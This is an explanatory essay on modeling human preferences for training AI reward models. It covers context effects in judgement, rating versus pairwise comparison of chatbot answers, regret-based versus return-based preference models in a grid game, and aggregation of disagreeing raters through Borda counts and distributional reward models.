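When the drift rate v is the difference between two options' scores, the diffusion model predicts choices with the same logistic curve as the Bradley-Terry model, and it also predicts response times. Both versions define v this way. The hyperbolic version scores an option by its discounted value, and the attribute-based version scores it by the weighted amount of money minus the weighted delay. If the simple version fits better, then one single-score rule has predicted choices better than another.

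### Choices about losses

*The Unified Tradeoff Model* (2024) points out that most experiments on choice over time use pairs of single payments, such as $20 today or $40 in a year. A rule that predicts these choices well may not predict other kinds well. For example, the ratio-based odds that improved discounting's performance in Wulff and van den Bos's reanalysis can't be used for losses, because the formula would require the logarithm of a negative number.

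A single score can represent a preference about the timing of losses if that preference depends only on each loss's own date. For example, a bill's score can include someone's dislike of its due date. But it can't include a dislike that applies to whichever of two bills is due later, because a bill due in March is later than one due in January but earlier than one due in June.

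## Judging an answer alone, in a pair or among several

Psychologists have tested whether the value people give an option depends on the other options shown with it, by keeping that option the same and changing the others. If people value each option independently, the value they give it should not change.

### Two second-hand dictionaries

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine that they were shopping for a used music dictionary and planned to spend between $10 and $50. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both dictionaries and priced each one, while the rest saw only one. An essay on the website Read the Sequences gives the average prices:

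| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | $24 | $20 |
| Seen together | $19 | $27 |

The $4 gap between the students who each saw only one dictionary could be due to chance (p = 0.1), but the $8 gap in the other direction (p < 0.001) and the change between the two gaps are not.

Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge alone. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is a defect. Someone who sees a single dictionary therefore prices it mostly by its cover. When they see it beside one with 20,000 entries, 10,000 looks small, and the number of entries starts to affect the price.

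A second experiment, about hiring a programmer, produced the same reversal. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in an unfamiliar language. The other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. Students who saw only one candidate offered $32,700 to the one with higher grades or $26,800 to the one with more experience. Those who saw both offered $31,200 and $33,200, respectively. This time the difference in offers was clear when students saw one candidate but doubtful when they saw both (p = 0.1).

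Hsee (1998) found a more extreme case with dinnerware. When each person saw only one set, people valued 24 intact pieces more highly than a set containing the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. The preference reversed when people saw both sets.

If comparing options works by showing people what counts as a good value, then telling them should work just as well. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) describe a test of this with 202 students and two CD players. One player held 5 discs and had 0.003% sound distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01%. All the students learned that less distortion was better, but only half learned that most players had distortion between 0.002% and 0.012%.

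| | 5 discs, 0.003% | 20 discs, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Range unknown, seen alone | $212 | $256 |
| Range unknown, seen together | $228 | $204 |
| Range known, seen alone | $222 | $177 |
| Range known, seen together | $222 | $186 |

Once students knew the range, they preferred the player with the better sound whether or not they saw the other player. These reversals therefore seem to come from missing information rather than from tastes that change with the other options shown.

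The dictionaries don't form a cycle either. Scores of 27 and 19 fit the students who saw both, and scores of 20 and 24 fit those who saw one, so no single pair of scores fits both groups. A developer who collects only comparisons won't see this conflict. This is a practical concern because chatbot users usually read one answer at a time. A rater who sees two medical answers may notice that one lacks a warning, whereas a user who sees only that answer may not. In that case the comparison is probably the better guide, just as the number of entries matters more than the cover to someone who wants to use the dictionary.

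### Rating answers and comparing them

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) ran the closest test of this with raters of language models. They took 500 pairs of answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot. Thirteen online workers rated the answers one by one on a scale from 1 to 7. Another 13 saw the answers in pairs and chose the better one or called them equal. Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined the verdicts of three. The researchers then turned the ratings into comparisons, so that a 5 beat a 4 and two 5s tied.

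They also had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 compare 42,000 pairs of answers. It compared each pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers recorded a tie if its choice changed.

| | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format and a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The formats gave different results for 59.4% of pairs when people judged and 58% when GPT-3.5 did, although the paper's introduction swaps these figures. Most of the disagreements involved ties. Opposite winners, the pattern Hsee found with dictionaries, were much rarer.

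The ratings tied in 40.8% of pairs, against 30.9% when workers compared the answers directly. Many of the rating ties probably come from the scale. Around 80% of the answers got more than 4 out of 7, and people often gave a perfect 7, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones.

Even so, 40.6% is low agreement, since two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same proportions of ties and wins would match about 33% of the time. But people who used the same format also disagreed a great deal. Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth worker's comparison against the majority of the other three, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, agreement between the two formats is 63.1% (40.6% plus half of the 45.0% of cases where only one format gave a tie). Changing the format therefore appears to have reduced agreement no more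 than changing the person did.

This comparison isn't quite fair, because the 63.1% is the agreement between two panels of three, and a panel should be more consistent than a single worker. If the format made no difference, the two panels should have agreed somewhat more than 62.7% of the time. Format may therefore have a real effect, but these figures aren't enough to calculate its size. To measure it, an experimenter would need the same raters to judge the same answers twice in each format.

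Noise could also explain why the two formats sometimes produced opposite winners. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed in about a third of cases. If each panel independently picked the worse answer 22% of the time, their winners would differ 34% of the time. That error rate is believable for these pairs, since the answers that got conflicting verdicts had closer ratings.

Bansal and colleagues suggest instead that raters attend to different qualities in the two formats. Their evidence is thin and partly contradictory. According to the abstract, people gave denser answers higher ratings but preferred accuracy when comparing pairs. But in the main text's example, workers comparing pairs preferred the dense answer, and workers rating it alone marked it down.

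In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), mostly at the chip company Nvidia, had the same people score answers and choose between them. Annotators saw two answers, scored each from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and other qualities, and then said which they preferred and how strongly. They could not call a tie, although they could reject both answers as invalid. The difference in helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of the preference. When two answers had equal helpfulness scores, the annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so a five-point scale evidently misses many real preferences. But the annotators could see both answers while scoring them, so the high correlation doesn't show how they would have judged either answer alone.

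The format also matters for training. Bansal and colleagues trained one scalar reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each model then picked the best of 64 answers from Alpaca, and human judges evaluated the picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When judges compared pairs, ordinary Alpaca answers won 33.9% of the time, the ratings-trained model's picks 39.2%, and the comparison-trained model's picks 45.1%. When judges rated answers singly, the comparison-trained model lost its advantage, gaining 4.3 points over ordinary Alpaca while the ratings-trained model gained 5.0. The experiment shows that a developer has to decide whose judgements, made under what conditions, the score should copy. It isn't evidence against using a single score, because both reward models gave each answer one number.

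### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In a more careful experiment, *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), the same three professional translators judged each translation in three ways. They marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two translations side by side, and chose the better of two without marking errors. The researchers measured how often two methods put a pair of translations in the same order, counting ties.

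| Methods compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Marking one at a time, and choosing between two | 0.554 |
| Marking two side by side, and choosing between two | 0.628 |
| Marking one at a time, and marking two side by side | 0.635 |

The last row changes only what is shown alongside the answer, which is what Hsee varied, and keeps the task the same. Agreement there is about as high as in the row above, where only the task changes. It drops further only when both change, as in Bansal's experiment.

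The side-by-side display helped translators notice errors. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators marked it in the same place in both 68% of the time when they saw the translations side by side, but only 27% of the time when they worked on one at a time. A check of 50 passages found many accuracy errors that the translators had missed when they saw only one translation. This looks like Hsee's effect in text, since a second translation can reveal what the first leaves out. However, the separate judgements date from 2023 and the side-by-side ones from 2024, so the gap in time may explain some of the difference.

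These differences largely disappeared in the averages. All three methods ranked the two translation systems in the same order in nine of the ten pairs compared. In the tenth, one method gave a different result, but it was not statistically significant. A format can therefore change many individual labels without changing which system ranks higher. Training a reward model depends more on the individual labels than ranking systems does.

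Two other studies also found that the formats mostly agree. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) reports that, in one dataset, experts' direct scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with Bradley-Terry scores fitted to human comparisons. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgements, individual annotators' rankings correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. The correlations were lower for ratings partly because annotators used the scale differently. One gave the highest or lowest mark to 10% of items and another to 81%. Comparisons remove much of this problem, because a generous rater is generous to both items.

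Developers increasingly use language models as judges, and comparing answers can make these judges easier to distract. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, added distracting features to answers and found that AI judges' preferences flipped in about 35% of comparisons, against 9% when the judges scored answers separately. Comparison drew attention to an attribute that didn't matter, rather than to an important one as in the dictionary example. Separate scores can also be unreliable. According to *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), AI judges' ratings of the same answer change from run to run and cluster near the top of the scale, which leaves many ties.

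### When a third answer changes the choice

Some developers show raters more than two answers. The Bradley-Terry model extends to larger sets, in which the probability of choosing A from A, B and C is

P(A) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B) + e^r(C))

Dividing P(A) by P(B) cancels the shared denominator and leaves e^(r(A) − r(B)), which doesn't involve C. This property is called independence from irrelevant alternatives. Adding an answer may reduce P(A) and P(B), but it has to reduce both by the same percentage.

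Rankings rely on the same property. Suppose a rater builds a ranking by choosing the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on, following the formula each time. The chance that A finishes above B is then the same as if the rater had seen only those two. This justifies splitting a ranking of nine answers into 36 comparisons, as OpenAI could do for InstructGPT. If the other answers affect the choice between A and B, some of those 36 labels partly reflect the seven answers outside the pair.

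Psychologists have described three context effects that break the rule. Take two answers scored out of 10 for accuracy and clarity: A gets 7 and 3, and B gets 4 and 6. Raters who see only these two split evenly. The percentages below are invented to show what happens when a third answer joins them:

| Third answer (accuracy, clarity) | Effect | Choose A | Choose B | Choose the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
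| None | – | 50% | 50% | – |
| Slightly worse than B on both (3, 5) | Attraction | 42% | 55% | 3% |
| More extreme than B (1, 9) | Compromise | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| A close paraphrase of B (4, 6) | Similarity | 50% | 25% | 25% |

In the attraction effect, adding a clearly worse version of B makes B more popular. In the compromise effect, B gains on A because the added option makes B the middle one. In the similarity effect, a paraphrase of B draws its support almost entirely from B. Independence requires A and B to remain equally popular in every row.

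A fixed mixture of orderings among raters could produce two of the three effects. The similarity effect is another form of the earlier spelling mistake example, so raters who value each answer separately can still produce it. A mixture of orderings could also produce the compromise figures, but 15% of raters would have to like the extreme answer best and still rank A above B, which would be odd because B lies between the other two. No fixed mixture can produce the attraction effect. Anyone who puts B first among three answers must also prefer it to A, so adding the third answer could not raise B's share from 50% to 55%.

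The attraction effect is also the one least certain to apply widely. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reported that it typically appeared when experimenters described every attribute with a number, but typically not when people saw a picture or experienced the product. The researchers who first demonstrated the effect replied that people must notice that one option is worse than another in every way, and must not already have a strong preference. In 2021 Trendl, Stewart and Mullett used films as the options and found no attraction effect. Chatbot answers are more like films than tables of numbers. A rater has to read two long texts closely to notice that one is worse in every way, so the effect may be weak in rankings of answers, though these experiments didn't test it there.

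A third option can also affect Hsee's reversals. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) reports that adding one changed the difference between separate and joint judgements.

### A fixed utility behind shifting choices

A person whose choices depend on the other options may still have a stable utility for each option. In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (NeurIPS 2024), De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues built a method for recovering these utilities. They started from a theory by the cognitive scientist Andrew Howes and others, in which people's utilities are fixed but people can't observe them exactly.

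The person in this model has two sources of evidence. One is a rough impression of each option's overall value, equal to the true utility plus random error. The other is a set of comparisons on single attributes, such as "B is clearer than A" or "about the same", some of which are wrong. The person uses all this evidence to calculate each option's expected utility, then chooses the option with the highest.

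A simplified version shows how a worse option can help B. Suppose a rater can tell which answer is better on each attribute but not by how much, and considers every level from 0 to 1 equally likely. When the rater sees only A and B, the more accurate answer has an expected accuracy of 2/3 and the other 1/3, and the clearer answer likewise has an expected clarity of 2/3 and the other 1/3. A and B are each better on one attribute, so both have an expected total of 1.

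Now add the answer that is slightly worse than B on both attributes. When the order of three values is the only thing known about them, their expected levels are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4:

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| B | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1¼ |
| Third answer | 1/4 | 1/2 | ¾ |

B now looks better than A, although the rater's utility is still accuracy plus clarity and neither answer has changed. The third answer gives the rater evidence that B's clarity is high and that its accuracy is not the lowest of the three. The students who learned from one dictionary how to judge the other reasoned in much the same way. When the third answer is the extreme one, the same calculation gives each of the three answers a total of 1, so this simplified version cannot explain the compromise effect on its own.

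Calculating the full model's choice probabilities exactly would take far too long, because it requires averaging over every impression the person might have had. De Peuter and colleagues instead trained neural networks to imitate the model, using artificial choices generated from it. They could then search for the utility that made a real person's recorded choices most probable. They also combined the model with an existing method, the linear context logit, so that the weight of each attribute can shift with the average attributes of the options shown.

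They tested these models on four sets of human choices. The figures are total log-loss on choices held back from training, so lower is better:

| Choices | Bradley-Terry | Linear context logit | Human-like model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Two voting districts | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Six cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Three rental properties | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

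The combined model beat Bradley-Terry on every dataset by 1% to 6%, although the linear context logit did best on the car data. The experimenters designed the hotel and property questions to produce context effects, so the gains might be smaller on ordinary questions.

The voting districts are a puzzle, because people chose between only two at a time and no third option could interfere. Every model in the comparison used a linear utility, in which each extra unit of an attribute always adds the same amount. That handicaps Bradley-Terry more than the others. Take a single attribute with levels x and y in the two options, and let its weight rise with their average, as in the linear context logit. The advantage of the first option is

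[w + a(x + y)/2] × (x − y) = (wx + ax²/2) − (wy + ay²/2)

The right-hand side is one option's score minus the other's, so the apparent effect of context is just a curved utility. The same is true with several attributes if any two affect each other's weights equally. A scalar reward model can learn curves, so it might have captured some of the gain on the districts without modeling context.

Predicting choices doesn't show that a model has found the right utility. The researchers could check this separately for the districts, which people judged by how compact they looked, because small groups had also ranked six larger sets. The utility that Bradley-Terry inferred from the two-way choices had an average rank correlation of 0.16 with those rankings, so it put about 58% of pairs in the same order. The human-like model reached 0.62, or about 81% of pairs, and the combined model 0.53. This improvement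 is much bigger than the gain in prediction. Some of it may come from prior knowledge that the researchers used in fitting the human-like models. They write that restricting the context part of each model was essential for getting utilities to agree with the rankings.

The method also learns from little data. In a replay of the property experiment, the researchers let each model pick 25 informative questions per person. From the first question onwards, both of their models predicted the remaining answers better than the older models did. In simulated design problems, such as designing the front of a car, the method made good recommendations after about ten questions, but this test was easier because the simulated designers chose according to the method's own model.

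De Peuter and colleagues haven't applied the method to chatbot answers. The method needs a list of attributes for every option and a fixed number of options per question, and it doesn't account for the work of reading and interpreting a text. In principle, though, a developer could use a model of context to interpret the raters' choices and still train the chatbot on the single utility behind them. The developer would have to replace the Bradley-Terry formula that links scores to choices, but could keep one score per answer.

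## When the true reward is known: people comparing paths in a game

De Peuter and colleagues could check a utility inferred from people's choices only when those people had also ranked the options. Games allow a stricter check because researchers can tell players what every event is worth, ask them to compare examples of play, and see whether an algorithm given only the comparisons recovers those values.

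### Two ways to score a path

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, used a game in which a van makes a delivery on a ten-by-ten grid. Each move onto ordinary road costs $1, and onto brick, $2. A coin on the square adds $1 and a roadblock subtracts $1. The game ends when the van reaches its destination, which pays $50, or hits a sheep, which costs $50. Participants learned these amounts and practised driving, then compared pairs of paths, most of them three moves long.

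Most algorithms that learn from such comparisons assume that people go by partial return, the sum of the rewards collected along the path. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums for two paths, then

P(path 1 preferred to path 2) = σ(R₁ − R₂)

This is the Bradley-Terry model with partial return as the score. It ignores where the van ends up, so a path can score well even if it leaves the van in a terrible position. Knox and colleagues proposed that people go by regret instead, which measures how far a path falls short of the best possible driving:

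regret = V(start) − [R + V(end)]

P(path 1 preferred to path 2) = σ(regret₂ − regret₁)

Here V is the most the van can still earn from a given square. A path made up only of best moves has zero regret.

Suppose the van is six moves from its destination on ordinary road. The first five moves cost $5 in total and the sixth pays $50, so V(start) is $45. One path takes the van three moves closer, and the other takes it three moves further away and ends on a coin.

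| | Towards the destination | Away, ending on a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −$3 | −$2 |
| Most it can still earn | $48 | $42 |
| Regret | $0 | $5 |

If one dollar counts as one point, the partial return model predicts that people will choose to drive away 73% of the time, because that path loses a dollar less. The regret model predicts that they will choose to drive towards the destination 99% of the time.

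Both rules give each path a single score that doesn't depend on the other path in the comparison. The score is R under one rule and minus the regret under the other. If regret predicts choices better, partial return is the wrong score, but a single score can still represent people's preferences.

### Which score people followed

Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people online. They removed 58 who did badly on a test of the rules and 35 who had preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. The remaining 50 people supplied 1,812 preferences. The researchers fitted each model's scale to part of the data and measured its log-loss on the rest:

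| Model | Log-loss |
|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Weighted version | 0.548 |

The weighted version also gives each path a single score, w₁V(start) + w₂R + w₃V(end), but with weights fitted to the data. Regret requires weights in the proportions −1, 1 and 1, while partial return requires 0, 1 and 0. The best fit was −0.53, 1 and 0.94. People gave the final position almost as much weight as the rewards along the way, but gave the starting position only about half the weight that regret requires. Someone who underweights the start will tend to favour a van that started in a good position over one that escaped from a bad one.

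None of the models predicted choices very accurately. Some of the loss was unavoidable, because participants could call two paths the same, and no model can have a loss below 0.693 on such an answer. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which partial return and regret disagree, so the difference between the two models might be smaller on ordinary pairs.

The data can't show whether any other score would fit perfectly. The 1,812 preferences covered 1,245 different pairs, so participants judged most pairs only once or twice, and the experiment wasn't designed to look for cycles.

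Regret also assumes that people can recognise the best moves, which was difficult from most squares in this game. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) suggests a rule called bootstrapped return, where choices depend on what the person believes will happen after the path ends. A player who hasn't noticed a shortcut would undervalue a path that leads to it. Marklund and Van Roy show theoretically that an algorithm can infer the goals of someone who chooses this way, even if their beliefs are wrong.

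### Recovering the rewards

Knox and colleagues then hid the true rewards from the algorithm and had it infer them from people's choices, once under each rule. They computed the best driving for the inferred rewards and scored it by the true ones, on a scale where random driving earns 0 and perfect driving earns 1.

With all 1,812 preferences, both rules led to nearly perfect driving, but partial return did so only because the researchers had collected extra data to help it. With the first 1,437 preferences alone, partial return scored −12.7, far worse than random driving, while regret scored 0.999. When the researchers split the full data into small sets of about 18 to 90 preferences, regret led to nearly perfect driving more often than partial return.

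The cause was that these scores have no natural zero. Adding $2 to the reward for every move doesn't change any prediction, because both three-move paths gain $6. But each move on ordinary road now earns $1 instead of costing $1, so a van can earn money forever by never arriving. The additional data fixed this by including paths that end after one or two moves, which gain only $2 or $4. Regret doesn't have this problem, because the added $2 would make driving to the destination a mistake, contrary to what people chose.

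Preferences based on partial return can also fail to reveal whether a risk is worth taking. Suppose a safe move pays nothing, and a risky one is equally likely to lose $10 or win a prize. A person who always prefers the path with the higher partial return will prefer winning to the safe move, and the safe move to losing, whether the prize is $9 or $11. But the risk is worth taking only if the prize is more than $10, so we can't tell from these choices which move is better.

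When outcomes depend on luck, the regret rule compares the best average result available before a move with the best average result available after choosing it. Someone who follows this rule judges the decision and ignores the luck. With a prize of $11, they prefer the risky move to the safe one even when the risky move loses. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited choices based on regret always identify the best way to play, while unlimited choices based on partial return sometimes don't.

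*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), a follow-up by the same group, examines the case where people choose by regret but the algorithm assumes partial return. The algorithm can then fit the choices perfectly by scoring each move as minus its regret, which the developer may mistake for the true reward. In the earlier example, the three moves towards the destination get 0 each, and the three moves away get −2, −2 and −1. These scores are useful for driving on that map, since the best move always gets 0. But they would be wrong if someone moved the destination, whereas the true reward of $50 for arriving would still apply.

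### Teaching people to follow a rule

A developer whose formula doesn't match people's choices can change the formula or try to change how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways of changing how people choose, using the same delivery game:

- **Showing the numbers.** The screen displayed each path's partial return or regret, but nobody told participants to use it. Each group had about 40 people.
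- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised choosing by it, with feedback. The group trained in regret learned a simpler equivalent, the biggest final score still possible. Each group had 10 people.
- **Rewording the question.** The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage regret. Each group had nine people.

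In a further experiment, participants trained on the delivery game and then compared paths in a game about a spaceship, with different rewards. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched each rule, first in the control group and then in the group steered towards that rule:

| Change | Matched partial return | Matched regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
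| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In every control group, regret matched more choices than partial return did, which supports the earlier finding. Perhaps for that reason, it was easier to move people towards partial return than towards regret. The researchers think regret training didn't carry over to the spaceship game because of fatigue. Participants trained in regret found it harder to stay focused than those trained in partial return, and rated themselves worse at calculating the quantity they had learned.

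Showing people the numbers isn't practical outside an experiment, because calculating them requires knowing the true rewards. Training is practical, but its measured effect also includes the effect of asking a different question. The researchers asked one trained group which path had the highest score so far and the other which had the highest possible final score. Both questions call for a calculation, whereas the control group reported a preference.

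The training and rewording experiments were also small, with only nine or ten people in each group. Their significance tests counted each pair of paths as a separate observation, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. The researchers replaced anyone who misunderstood the game or preferred hitting a sheep. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial-return groups, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. The final groups may therefore have differed in more than their training.

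Rewording the question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to random places, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They hoped people would judge where the van actually ended up, including any luck. The clearest effect was that choices better fitted regret, which ignores luck.

### Better answers or a better fit?

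Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they try to change only how a person turns a hidden reward function into choices, not the reward function itself. The game lets them test part of this claim because they taught everyone the same rewards and can compare the rewards participants learned with those the algorithm infers. They also considered whether the training had simply taught people the rewards more thoroughly. If it had, one group's choices should have been the best fit for both rules, but each group's choices were the best fit for its own rule.

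Making choices fit a rule better did not always help recover the rewards. Training in partial return raised the match between choices and the rule from 53.7% to 75.5%, yet the rewards inferred from those choices led to worse driving than the control group's. Too few of the paths ended early, so the algorithm could again add a constant to every move. Driving improved after the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons that included paths that ended early. In the spaceship game, training in regret left the match unchanged, but the inferred rewards led to good driving more often.

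Success in the game means recovering the experimenters' rewards, which may not be what participants wanted. After the training experiment, the researchers asked people how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for people trained in regret and 4.2 for people trained in partial return, who apparently followed a rule they often disagreed with.

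When raters give opinions about text, no one has taught them a correct reward, so a developer can't tell in this way whether training has helped them express their preferences or replaced those preferences. If a company trained raters always to choose the longer answer, a score equal to the answer's length would fit their choices perfectly, but it wouldn't show which answers they like. A rule such as "choose the answer with fewer factual errors" is more sensible, but it could also hide the opinion of a rater who would have chosen a clearer answer with one small mistake.

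People may not always have a settled preference to recover. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that people often answer without holding a genuine opinion, or form a preference on the spot from cues in the question. They say this is common for the value judgements that matter most in training AI. For such judgements, rewording the question may help create the preference it is meant to measure.

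Training in partial return told people which path to call better. It is easier to defend giving raters facts relevant to their own goals and leaving the choice to them. For example, Hsee's students judged CD players differently once they knew the normal range of sound distortion, and a rater who sees that an answer contains a false claim may likewise change their mind for a good reason.

The choice between partial return and regret matters less for single answers than for long tasks. Two answers to the same prompt start from the same point, and if training treats the conversation as finished after the answer, there are no later rewards, so the two rules make the same prediction. They can differ when the conversation continues. A clarifying question may be less useful at first than an immediate guess but can lead to a much better answer on the next turn. A rater who goes by partial return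 would choose the guess, while one who goes by regret could choose the question.

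## Raters who disagree with one another and with themselves

Everyone who played the delivery game learned the same rewards, but people who rate chatbot answers have different tastes. Reward models are usually trained on these raters' pooled choices, without a record of who made each one. Even if each rater's choices fit a score perfectly, there may be no single score that fits the pooled choices.

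### Consistent raters, cyclic majorities

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe compare three answers. Ana cares only about accuracy, Ben only about brevity and Chloe only about warmth.

| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Ana ranks the answers A-B-C, Ben ranks them B-C-A, and Chloe ranks them C-A-B. Ana and Chloe prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Chloe prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle, even though each rater has a utility, the number in one column. The same cycle appears even if all three raters care about every attribute but each counts a favourite three times as much as the other two.

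The vote shares match those of the supervisor who chose between three meeting places, so a Bradley-Terry model again predicts 50% for every pair. But these orderings come from different people, not from one person on different days.

Voting theorists often estimate how likely such cycles are by assuming that each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking, independently of the others. Three raters can rank three answers in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle, so the chance is 5.6%. It rises only to 8.8% as the number of raters grows without limit. The number of answers matters much more:

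| Answers | Chance that no answer beats every other by majority (very many raters) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8.8% |
| 4 | 17.5% |
| 5 | 25.1% |
| 10 | 48.9% |

With four or more answers, a cycle can also appear below a clear winner, so the chance of a cycle somewhere is higher still.

Real raters agree far more than this calculation assumes. In a very large crowd, if even a small share of raters hold the same ranking and everyone else's rankings are spread evenly, the majorities follow the shared ranking and no cycle appears. Cycles are also impossible, ties aside, if the answers differ only in length and each rater prefers the one closer to their own ideal length. The rater with the middle ideal is on the winning side of every vote, so the majorities follow that person's ranking. The table's percentages are therefore a benchmark for complete disagreement, not an estimate for chatbot ratings. Cycles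 are most plausible where raters disagree about several attributes at once, as Ana, Ben and Chloe do.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Pooling can distort a score even without a cycle. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. It could be who the rater is, what instructions they received, what day it is or a random lapse of attention.

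"Distributional Preference Learning" gives the example of a company whose chatbot advises students on college admissions. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. Most of the customers are well off and would rather see something else. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

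A Bradley-Terry model trained on votes from raters with different preferences provably ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of votes an answer wins against the others. The name comes from an election method that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower. The proof assumes that every pair of answers appears equally often in the data and that the model can give each answer any score.

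The result follows from how training works. Leaving aside any penalty for large scores, the loss is lowest when each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

sum over rivals of σ(r(A) − r(rival)) = sum over rivals of P(A preferred to rival)

The left side rises with A's score, so an answer that wins more votes in total must get a higher score, regardless of who voted for it or how strongly they felt.

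Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case in which the Borda count and average utility disagree. Three groups of raters have these utilities for three answers:

| Share of raters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

A beats both B and C with 60% of the vote, while B beats C with 90%. On average, A wins 60% of its votes, B 65% and C 25%, so the Bradley-Terry model ranks B first. The best-fitting scores predict that 54% of choices will favour B over A, but only 40% do.

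A has the highest average utility and wins a majority against each of the others, yet the fitted scores rank it second. A single score per answer can match the majority on every pair, for example 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. The error comes from fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to a population in which one answer divides people much more than the others do.

Hidden context would do less harm if it affected every answer in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the model ranks answers by average utility when raters' departures from the average behave like independent noise with the same distribution for every answer, provided that distribution meets a mild condition.

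In general, no method can recover average utility from comparisons alone, because a vote doesn't record how much the voter cares. Suppose half the raters would gain 3 points of utility if B replaced A and the other half would lose 1, for an average gain of 1 point. If half would instead gain 1 and the others lose 3, the average would be a loss of 1 point. The votes split evenly in both cases, so the data are identical.

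It isn't obvious that a developer should want average utility anyway. Averaging assumes that a point is worth the same to everyone, and it gives the most influence to people with the strongest feelings. That would help the low-income students, but the researchers warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count has a weakness too, because it can reward dishonesty. A rater who wants B to come first can help by voting against B's strongest rival in every comparison, even when they prefer the rival to the other option.

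### A range of scores for each answer

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version, the network returns a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Training uses the same comparisons as before, with no record of who made them.

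An answer's spread affects how its win rate changes with the quality of its rival. In the example above, B beats C 90% of the time, so B must usually be much better, yet A beats each of them 60% of the time. The model can come close to these figures only by giving A a very wide distribution, so that its score is often well above both rivals' scores and often well below them.

This version can't represent a majority cycle, because the answer with the higher mean always wins more than half the votes. Another version can, because it gives each answer a probability for each of ten possible scores. Suppose A's score is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, B's to be 1, 6 or 8, and C's to be 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each five times out of nine.

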